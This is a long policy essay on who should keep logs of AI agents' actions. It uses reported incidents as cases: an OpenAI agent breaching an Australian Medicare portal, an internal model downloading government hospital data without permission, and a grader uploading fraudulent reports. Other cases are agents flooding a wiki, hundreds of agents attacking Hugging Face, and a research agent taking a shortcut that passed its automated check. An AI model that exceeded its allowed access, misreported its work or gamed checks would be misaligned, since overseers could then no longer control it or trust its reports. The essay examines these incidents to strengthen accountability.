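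Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

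OpenAI held the record of the agent's run. Services Australia held whatever its own server had logged of the visit, and had noticed nothing wrong in almost twelve weeks. The discovery supports operator custody, because Australia might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI had not kept its logs and decided to search them.

The delay in reporting the breach counts against letting the operator keep the record. OpenAI had not documented the breach until nearly eight weeks after it happened, and took another four to tell the agency, Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation so it could give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia asks anyone who finds a weakness to report it "as soon as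 possible" (*Report a cyber security system risk*).

Once it had the email, Services Australia could test for itself whether the weakness existed. Finding out what the agent had done with it was harder, because the agency had to set OpenAI's description against traces of a visit almost three months old. OpenAI's description also changed:

| OpenAI's account | Internal files | Files written to the server | Credentials |
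|---|---|---|---|
| Email to Services Australia, 10 September | Read in part; list of files obtained | One small test file | No evidence of access |
| Statement to the press, about 24 September | File names | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Published account, 28 September | Retrieved | Yes | Retrieved |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes at length. It is more damaging to the company than the email was, so a cover-up seems unlikely. OpenAI had probably got further in its investigation by then. Still, for eighteen days the agency had an incorrect written assurance about credentials, while OpenAI held the agent's full record.

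Services Australia was partly responsible for that ignorance. OpenAI's first email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask for details until 22 September, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites.

The public had less information than the agency. Albanese said that the agent had written files to the server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) called this the least independently supported part of the story, because OpenAI's public statement did not mention it. But OpenAI had privately told the agency about a test file two weeks earlier.

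### Nineteen incident reports

OpenAI also publishes reports of its agents' misbehaviour on a page it set up after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a batch of six in mid-September, and Forlini had counted 19 by 16 October. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public.

The reports contain information that outsiders could hardly get elsewhere, such as extracts from chains of thought, and some of it is embarrassing. In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI disclosed that the automated grader scoring the task had not consistently flagged this behaviour and had marked some of the answers correct. In another case, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent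 reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Operators increasingly use AI to review AI, so even an honest operator may have to question whether its own files are reliable.

OpenAI did not name the government website with the hospital data, and it did not immediately answer when Fortune asked which one it was. There may be a good reason, since naming the site could draw attention to its weaknesses. But a reader who doesn't know whose site it was can't ask the owner for its logs and compare them with OpenAI's account.

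The wording of an operator's report can be as hard to check as the facts in it. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". Satter (2026) notes in *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* that the company did not respond when asked whether this meant there had been some attempts, though anyone with the logs could count them.

Outsiders discovered one episode through records kept by a third party. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Moderators had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune.

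OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the case similar to others it had already reported, and that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Both points are reasonable. They also confirm that OpenAI alone had decided whether the public needed to know, and the public learned of that decision only because a wiki, unlike a bank or a shop, keeps an edit history that outsiders can read.

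These choices also affect outside research. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR says the published material often contains very little information, which makes the incidents harder to grade and interpret. The list isn't evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that companies missing from it have well-behaved agents.

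Even a diligent internal review may miss a lot. Ghanem and Al-Bander built a mathematical model of a conventional internal audit, in which a company's own team and a second AI agent work from the provider's logs. They assume that the team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault, and that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the audited agent's misses because both agents belong to the same model family. On these assumptions, the audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Nobody has measured either assumed percentage in a real company, so the 5.9% is only an illustration. The more robust result is that the audit finds no faults in half of the fault classes, whatever the two percentages are.

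### Duties instead of a new holder

Operators can reply that these failures call for stricter duties and that moving the records would not have helped. An independent custodian that only stored OpenAI's logs would not have found the Medicare breach any sooner, because someone still had to search them. A law could instead require operators to preserve logs unaltered, report serious incidents quickly and open the records to investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* takes this approach and recommends what incident reports should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask.

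Much then depends on how the reporting system is designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out the choices, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether near misses count, how the duty is enforced and what happens afterwards. The Medicare case shows why the recipient matters. OpenAI's email reached a mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

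The AI Act imposes several of these duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 21, if an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to the logs under the provider's control. Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the incident's causes.

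It is doubtful whether these rules would have covered the Medicare breach, even in Europe. The Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and it limits "serious incidents" to events such as deaths, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. If a 15-day limit had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did but still almost ten weeks after the breach.

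Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware would not shorten that part. It may even give the company a reason not to look. Lawmakers would have to add a duty to monitor, which only the operator can carry out at this scale. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and has blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation.

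A duty to preserve should suspend deletion as soon as an operator learns of an incident, because the minimum retention period may end before a case reaches court. If OpenAI had kept the logs of the June breach for only the six months the AI Act requires, it could have deleted them from 19 December. The Australian government released its correspondence about the breach on 23 November, less than four weeks before that date, and any court case would come much later.

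An operator can let outsiders examine its records while still keeping them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. METR and Redwood were to publish their own report. OpenAI agreed to this after a breach that the victim had already detected and that became public within days. A legal right of access would extend the same scrutiny to cases that an operator would rather handle quietly, provided that the penalty for a missing log is worse than the consequences of disclosing it.

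Such a right is most useful when investigators can tell that a record should exist. An examiner who suspects that a broker has lost an order ticket can compare the broker's archive with the exchange's list of trades. When an agent ends up on a third party's website, the only other record may be the site's server log. The site's owner may not know that the log matters and may delete it on schedule before the operator's email arrives.

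## The platform keeps the record

Platforms often have their own records of what an operator's agent did. The model provider receives each prompt and returns the model's answer, the cloud host logs which account opened which file, and the payment network processes the charge. The operator didn't write these records and normally can't edit them, so a platform may be able to produce evidence that the operator would rather get rid of.

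Platforms also see many operators at once. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email accounts on Microsoft's servers. The US State Department noticed odd activity in its own mailboxes and told Microsoft, which traced the same group to 21 other organisations and 503 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims.

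Investigators of agents may need the same overview. When a customer complains that a shopping agent ignored "do not buy", the agent's operator can treat the complaint as a one-off, while a card network might see the same complaint about that agent at fifty retailers. A model provider could check whether agents from unrelated operators started ignoring such instructions after the same model update. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly argues that some safety risks appear only across several interactions, such as when people spread an attack over many accounts or an agent keeps going after its user has told it to stop.

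A platform can impose one format on everyone who uses it. Audit records for Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, have fields for the agent's name and version, the model behind it, and each file or email it read, created or changed. An investigator who has learned this format can interpret any customer's log. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to be crucial to the spread of *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. A payment network could likewise require the task reference that nobody had in the shirt dispute.

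Finally, a small operator has little to offer a platform in return for getting rid of an awkward log, and the platform will probably outlive the operator. Large customers have more leverage. Anthropic required customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, which many companies with sensitive data disliked. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic began to back away from this requirement in September and promised a system that would eventually give these customers the privacy of zero retention. In late November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still listed the 30-day rule, with exceptions only where the company expressly authorises them.

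A model provider also sees less than the operator does. When Anthropic's models operate a computer, the customer's own software takes the screenshots and carries out the clicks. The provider sees the model's request to press "buy" but learns what happened next only from what that software sends back. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide for developers, therefore recommends recording in the *harness*, the operator's program that assembles each prompt and executes each tool call. The guide calls the harness the only layer that handles everything worth recording.

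### What platforms keep in late 2026

OpenAI stores API prompts and responses in logs that it uses to detect abuse, and deletes them after 30 days. Anthropic describes its default inconsistently. It says in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but in its technical documentation that it doesn't retain conversations by default, except for the models under the 30-day rule. Both companies keep data longer where the law requires it, and Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

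Some services for agents keep records much longer:

| Record | Contents | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI abuse logs | Prompts, responses, results of automated checks | Up to 30 days |
| Agents on OpenAI's hosted service | The agent's stored state | Until the customer deletes it |
| Agents on Anthropic's hosted service | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic's sessions on users' own machines (business plans) | Transcripts | Six years, or the customer's own period |
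| Anthropic's activity feed | Who did what and when, without the conversation | Six years |
| Microsoft's Copilot audit log | User, time, agent, files opened | 180 days |

Customers can delete most of the transcripts that last for years. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* warns that deleting content through the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving and managing such records, is immediate and permanent. The records that customers are less able to tamper with either expire within months or leave out the conversation. An operator that wanted to hide what its agent had been told could often delete the transcript or wait for the record to expire.

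Some customers can arrange *zero data retention*, which both companies must approve. The provider then doesn't store prompts or responses once it has answered. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. Exceptions include images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Otherwise, the provider has no evidence to offer either side in a dispute over what the model received.

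The customer's senior administrators hold most of the power to export records. In Anthropic's business products, only an organisation's owners can export the audit log, which covers the past 180 days and omits chat titles and contents. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* states that only the "Primary Owner" can turn on the API for Claude Enterprise. If the shirt agent's operator were such a customer, these people would be its own staff. The shopper and the retailer would have to ask them for the log or get a court to order its release.

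Where the record is kept can also depend on where the operator rents the model. If the operator uses Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud company keeps the data that Anthropic's rule requires. Other firms sell agent-log dashboards such as LangSmith and Langfuse. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that these dashboards help an honest operator find faults, but are designed on the assumption that one party both produces and reads the logs and that the logs can be changed.

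### Gaps in Microsoft's logs

The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion through a log of access to individual emails, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Department staff noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had written to use that log went off. Microsoft had not detected the intruders itself, and the Commerce Department, another victim, learned of them from Microsoft a week later. By then the group had been in some mailboxes for weeks, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

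Microsoft dated the first access in the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion to 15 May. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have come earlier, since standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days and older evidence could have been deleted. An operator that discovers a fault in its agent after two months could likewise find that its model provider has deleted the relevant logs.

In July 2023, Microsoft promised to give customers without premium licences access to more logs at no extra cost (Foley, 2023, *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*). It also raised the default retention period from 90 days to 180, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. The board wanted all cloud companies to log every access to customers' business data, including their own, and to give customers those logs free for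 at least six months.

Microsoft's standard subscriptions now include audit records for its own AI products. But for other companies' AI applications, Microsoft charges by the number of records and collects none until the customer turns on billing. A business that uses agents from several vendors could therefore have logs only for Microsoft's agents.

The next failure affected logs that customers already had a right to. Late on 2 September 2024, Microsoft's internal monitoring software began failing to upload some log data. Engineers had triggered the bug while rolling out a fix for another. They noticed the problem on 5 September, and two weeks later they began restarting the software periodically as a workaround, which only partly worked. The gaps affected sign-in records, security alerts and the history of a service that signs software, and Microsoft could not recover some of the data.

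Cybersecurity Dive quotes a Microsoft vice president saying the company had rolled back the change and told every affected customer. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data but had not been told. Microsoft found no sign of an attack, but anyone who broke into an affected customer's systems in those weeks may have left less evidence behind. If each customer had kept its own logs, a bug like this would probably have damaged only one company's records at a time. Linking the entries in a hash chain before uploading them would have let each customer see where entries were missing, though it would not have saved the data.

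The third gap was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an audit entry for it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that a user could cause this by asking for a summary without a link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the audit log recording it. Korman found the gap by accident while trying to produce log entries for a product test, so ordinary users had probably caused it by accident too.

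Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a similar request, made a few days later, for which the log did list the file. But fixing new entries doesn't fill in old ones, and Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the fault a year before Korman did, so some customers' logs may have been incomplete for at least that long.

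Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, which would have put it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its initial reason was that customers didn't need to take any action, though the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended in 2024 that cloud companies list such flaws anyway. A customer who doesn't know about the gap could still use one of these logs to argue in good faith that nobody opened a file.

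All three cases involve Microsoft, but that is weak evidence that other platforms keep better logs. Microsoft has more than a billion customers, and many outsiders test its products. Korman's discovery suggests that a gap can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody compares the log with what the software did.

### When the platform's own model is the suspect

With Copilot, Microsoft supplied the assistant, wrote the log and decided whether to tell anyone that the log was wrong. Model providers are in a similar position whenever an operator blames the model. Suppose the shirt agent's operator says it passed on the instruction "do not buy" and the model ignored it. The provider may have the only other copy of the prompt. It was a fairly neutral witness in the dispute between the shopper and the operator, but now it stands to lose customers if the operator is right.

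The 2023 intrusion shows how this can go wrong without anyone destroying evidence. The intruders had used a Microsoft signing key to forge their access credentials, so the main question was how Microsoft had lost the key. Microsoft had no logs that showed this. Its staff worked through 46 hypotheses, and on 6 September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked through a *crash dump*, a file that a computer saves when a program fails.

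Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers needed to know whether anyone had found and closed the hole. It recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. Because Microsoft held the records, customers were left with a wrong explanation for six months and had no records of their own to challenge it.

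Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a partial check on the company's own staff, a service that records each time an employee views a business customer's prompts or responses. Within two business days, the customer sees the employee's team and the reason for the access, but not the employee's name. In a beta version, Anthropic also commits these events to a transparency log that the customer can check.

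This service is better than a promise in a contract, but it covers little of the evidence needed in a dispute over what an agent did. Customers must ask for it, and Anthropic decides who is eligible. It excludes consumer plans and the agents that Anthropic hosts, and it doesn't record routine processing by automated systems. It also relies on Anthropic's internal tools to report every viewing. Even a complete list would show only who had looked at the prompt about the shirt. The customer would still need its own copy of the prompt to check that the provider had produced the right one.

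### The order to keep deleted chats

A court has already had to decide what evidence a platform must keep in a lawsuit over its own model. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want ChatGPT's past answers as evidence that it reproduces their articles. According to The Decoder, they accused OpenAI of destroying evidence through automated deletion.

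On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it conflicted with data protection law, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June (Gülen, 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*).

The duty to save new data lasted 136 days. It ended on 26 September under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which the two sides had negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving output for accounts associated with websites the publishers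 had listed.

The 20 million conversations that OpenAI later had to hand over were a separate matter from this order, though Gülen's article treats the order as if it covered them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports Wang's decision in November 2025 that the publishers could have them in anonymised form. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they all predate the preservation order. The sample left out business, education and API customers.

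eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* explains that Wang refused to reconsider because she found the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient. A district judge agreed on 5 January 2026, according to Berg's *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding on the publishers' request to punish OpenAI. The two sides were still disputing evidence at that point.

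The publishers had a fair point, since OpenAI's deletion schedule determined how much evidence about its own model would survive. But the order also required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats of many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Litigants can demand this in one motion because one company holds everyone's records.

Agents' logs would make the problem worse. A court can remove names from a sample of chats and still learn how often the model copies an article. But in a dispute about a purchase, the name, address and order number are part of the evidence, and removing them may leave a record that nobody can match to the charge.

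OpenAI is trying to look for patterns of misuse without keeping the content. Its Private Safety Processing, which it began testing with customers in August 2026, lets customers store their own prompts and responses. OpenAI's automated systems examine them for signs of misuse, and its staff see only the category and severity of an alert. This preserves some of the platform's ability to see activity across customers, but connecting events at different companies may be harder when each holds its own data.

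In another version, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form and rules out human review "unless required by applicable law", so a court could presumably still obtain it. If the customer stores the content instead, a court that wanted the shirt agent's prompt would have to ask the operator, which might already have deleted it.

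## The user keeps the record

If users kept the records of what their agents did, the shopper in the shirt dispute would already have the instruction "do not buy" and the list of clicks that followed it, and would not have to ask the operator or a model provider for either.

Users have a good claim to these records because the agent acts in their name and through their accounts. When it buys something unwanted, the money usually leaves the user's account, and the user then has to persuade a bank, a retailer or the operator to return it. This is harder if the user has to request the record, because the holder can refuse, wait for the retention period to run out, or edit the record before handing it over. A shopper with a $30 complaint has far less influence than the Australian agency in charge of the Medicare portal, which waited twelve weeks for OpenAI's first email about an agent on the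 agency's own website.

Companies also tell users that they are in charge. OpenAI's launch announcement for its ChatGPT agent told customers "you're always in control". Passi and Singh (2026) quote this line in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, and warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that other people's design choices made likely. Users need evidence to contest that blame.

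Having the user keep the log also has practical advantages. The log survives if the operator goes bankrupt, and it stays out of a company archive where one break-in or court order could expose it along with millions of others.

### The Right to History

Zhang built PunkGo, the logging system for personal computers described earlier, to implement the *Right to History*, the principle that people have a right to a complete, verifiable and tamper-evident record of every action an AI agent takes on their own hardware. Data protection law already lets people see the data companies hold about them. Zhang argues that they should also be able to see what software did on their behalf.

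No law grants this right yet. Zhang suggests that PunkGo would let individuals comply on their own with the EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight. But most households wouldn't have to comply, because the Act's duties on deployers don't cover purely private use.

PunkGo's central program, the *kernel*, controls what enters the log. It recognises four kinds of action: reading something, creating something, changing something and running a command. Suppose an agent on a home computer tries to change a shopping list. The kernel checks that the agent has permission to change that file, works out how much of the agent's budget the change will use, and reserves that amount. It then checks that the agent's submission has the required fields, deducts the reserved amount and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. Finally, it returns a receipt with the entry's number and digest.

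The budget, which Zhang calls energy, stops one agent from flooding the system. In the tested version, reading uses no energy, creating uses 10 units, changing uses 15, and running a command uses 25 plus one unit for every 256 bytes of output.

Zhang defines five *invariants*, properties that should hold at all times whatever the agent does:

| Invariant | Guarantee | Result of Zhang's test |
|---|---|---|
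| Append-only | New entries follow old ones, and nothing changes or removes an old one | An entry edited directly in storage no longer matched its digest |
| Completeness | Every permitted action within budget has an entry | All 15 permitted actions appeared in the log |
| Integrity | The root always matches the log's current contents | A separate program verified all ten entries |
| Boundary enforcement | The kernel never accepts an action outside the agent's permissions | All seven attempts ended as the permissions required |
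| Energy conservation | No agent can spend more than it has | With 100 units, an agent made six changes at 15 each, and the kernel refused the seventh |

Zhang supports each invariant with a short proof sketch, and leaves computer-checked proofs for later. All five assume that the kernel itself works correctly.

The user can also list actions that must wait for approval, and the kernel records both the request and the answer. In the shirt dispute, a log like this could show whether the user approved the checkout. If the user refuses a request or doesn't respond in time, the agent loses 20% of the budget it had reserved, which discourages repeated requests.

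The approval is a limited safeguard. The agent runs commands itself and reports them afterwards, so the kernel can stop an unwanted purchase only if the agent's software requests approval before making it.

Zhang tested PunkGo on a fast desktop computer. Recording took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for a read action and about 1.3 milliseconds for the other actions, and the kernel could handle roughly 400 actions per second. Zhang expects a personal agent to perform between a few hundred and a few thousand actions a day, so speed shouldn't be a problem at first.

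But these tests started with empty logs. In the tested version, the program loads the digests of all earlier entries each time it adds a new one, so recording slows down as the log grows. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries and gave up because filling it took too long. At 1,000 actions a day, a user would reach that size in a little over three months. Zhang says loading fewer digests at a time would fix the slowdown.

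### A log that its owner can rewrite

PunkGo works only on a machine that the user controls. If the shirt agent runs in the operator's data centre, none of its actions pass through the user's kernel, and the user again has to ask the operator for a copy of the record. On a work laptop, the employer's administrators can usually change the software and the files, so in practice the employer has custody.

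Coding agents suit the design better because they edit files on the user's own computer, even when the model runs elsewhere. PunkGo now offers an add-on called PunkGo Jack that records each tool call in the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Its documentation says, "You can't backdate it, you can't delete it, you can't forge it," and compares the add-on to a dashcam.

The same page later acknowledges that an administrator with the signing key could still rebuild the whole log. On a home computer, that administrator is the user. PunkGo gives a similar warning about the newer kernel. Users who keep the record this way can also rewrite it, so the log is better evidence for them than for a bank that has to decide whether to believe them.

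The promise about backdating is the most reliable of the three. By default, the add-on sends the log's latest state, at most once every five minutes, to a free timestamping service run by DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates. The service signs that state together with the time. A user who rewrites an October log in December cannot get an October timestamp for the new version.

Timestamping the log helps a good deal against a shopper who invents an instruction after seeing the charge. It doesn't stop a user from deleting the log or turning off the timestamps, which takes one line in a settings file. A user could also keep two logs from the start and have both timestamped, though few people would prepare that carefully to avoid a small charge.

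### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act takes a weaker approach, in which the operator keeps the records and the user has a right to see them. Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", meaning it must put the user's interests first, much as a trustee would. The bill calls such a program a "custodial user agent", though "custodial" here does not refer to keeping records. The discussion draft covers agents that users authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers.

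Under the U.S. Senate draft of June 2026, the company behind an agent must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent keeps its real-time records and hands them over on request. If the agent passes part of a task to another company's agent, the second agent owes the user the same duties, which would help when evidence is spread along a chain of agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce these duties and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

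The draft leaves out much of what a user would need in a dispute. It sets no retention period or deadline for answering requests, and it does not require tamper-evident records. It also covers only "actions taken on the user's behalf", which may not include the user's own instructions. If it doesn't, an operator could hand over a complete list of clicks but leave out the user's instruction "do not buy". The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have 180 days to identify or write technical standards, including for auditable records, which could later fill some of these gaps.

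The draft says that the duty cannot be waived, limited or modified by contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". If waivers were allowed, operators would probably put them in terms that hardly anyone reads.

This protection is weakened by an exception for records that the user told the agent to delete, which the office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* also sets out. People should be able to clear a private history, and an operator secretly keeping a copy would be worse than losing the record. But an operator could offer automatic deletion as a setting and argue that everyone who turned it on had ordered the deletion. It could also refuse a request for a record by claiming that the user had told the agent to delete it, and the evidence for that claim would be in the operator's own logs. The draft does not suspend deletion once a dispute begins.

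The introduced bill, S. 5051, appears to keep the main duty and the bar on waivers. Davis Wright Tremaine lists "maintaining real-time auditable records" among the bill's non-waivable duties. The June draft used "auditable" only for the technical standards, so the introduced version may be slightly stricter. The firm's summary does not mention the exception for deleted records.

The U.S. Senate record lists Warner as the only sponsor. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

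Even if the draft passed, users would depend heavily on the FTC, because they could complain to the agency but would have no right to sue for their records. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the FTC has become more politicised and less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of such agencies. An operator with friends in government might therefore have little fear of FTC action over a shopper's missing log.

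The draft also counts people who run their own agents as providers. They would have to register with the FTC, keep records, and hand those records over to themselves.

### Reading a record and having a copy

If users only have a right to read the log, the operator still holds it. The operator could instead automatically send users a copy while the agent works, so that they have their own record without having to record everything at home. Neither Zhang nor the draft Act proposes this, but shops do something similar when they email a receipt.

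| | Right to request | Copy sent during the task | Recording at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the record | Operator | Operator | User's own software |
| Who can delete it | Operator | Each party, its own copy only | User |
| Does it work for agents in the cloud? | Yes | Yes | No |
| If the operator closes | Record may disappear | User's copy survives | Record survives |
| If the holder edits it later | User may never know | The two copies differ | Outsiders need an earlier timestamp or digest |

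When an agent runs on someone else's servers, the only realistic way to give the user custody of the record is to send them a copy during the task. The copy must arrive before anyone complains, since one sent afterwards could already contain edits. The operator could still omit an entry from both copies. A user who saves the files to an old laptop may lose them, but could store a backup with another company, encrypted so that only the user can read it.

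Some operators will object that full logs would reveal to competitors how their agents work. They could leave out their hidden instructions to the model and still send the user's messages, the tool calls and the approvals. Those records would probably be enough to settle the shirt dispute.

### Ninety messages for one answer

A complete log can be too long for its owner to use. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this one-sentence question, and anyone who wanted to check their work would have had to read 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour.

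Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so the automatic check passed them.

When the scientists checked the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists needed the record to find this out, but they also needed to know how to analyse fly movements. A customer whose agent compared pensions or insurance policies might have a complete record of a similar shortcut and not notice the mistake.

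The laboratory's work is harder to check than most shopping, and its staff were looking for mistakes in method. A shopper usually has a narrower question, such as whether the agent asked before it bought the shirt, and could find the answer with one search of a well-organised log. Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

Users don't have to read their own logs. PunkGo can export entries from any period together with proofs, so the user could give them to a lawyer, a consumer organisation or another AI system. That is a good reason to give users custody even if they can't interpret the logs themselves. The argument is weaker for small claims, because few people will pay an expert to investigate a dispute over a $30 shirt.

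It is harder to find out why an agent did something than what it did. Passi and Singh found that users often could not tell from the available information why an agent had chosen a tool or relaxed a constraint. An explanation the agent writes afterwards may be incomplete or wrong. Goodman points out that no reliable record of an agent's reasons exists yet, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

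### When the user is the problem

Users can also misremember or misrepresent what they asked for. Suppose the shopper wrote, "Find me a shirt for under $30, I need it by Friday," and later claims to have asked only for suggestions. The log would contain the words but could not prove what the user meant. Goodman notes that people weigh price, quality, status and ethics when they shop, and an agent may have to guess how much each matters. Investigators may struggle to tell whether the agent made an honest mistake or favoured its provider.

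A user who controls the only full log can also choose which part to show. The shopper might export the ten minutes that include "do not buy" and leave out the next ten, which include "all right, order it". Each exported entry would still pass its check. PunkGo numbers its entries consecutively, so a bank that also had a later root could see that the log continued and ask for the rest. If the shopper claims that the rest is gone, the bank has to decide how much to believe.

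Many users really will have lost the record, because a household often has one laptop and no backup, whereas a company can employ someone to back up its logs. Zhang also plans to have PunkGo encrypt entries so that organisations can erase them by destroying the keys. Users who lost such a key by accident would lose the contents too.

The position is weakest when the user has done something wrong. Someone who uses an agent to run a scam has a strong reason to delete its log. Neither Zhang's design nor the draft AI AGENT Act would prevent the deletion, although the draft would let large platforms block agents that repeatedly help with fraud or other malicious activity.

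The attack on Hugging Face shows how bad this could get. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that METR found more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had carried out the attack. OpenAI was running the agents for its own tests, so it was both operator and user, and letting the user keep the record would have left all of it with OpenAI.

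Supporters of user custody can answer much of this by proposing that the operator also be required to keep a copy of the log for a fixed period. A dishonest user could not then destroy all the evidence, and a careless user who lost the log could recover it. If an outsider held a dated digest of the log, neither side could change its copy undetected.

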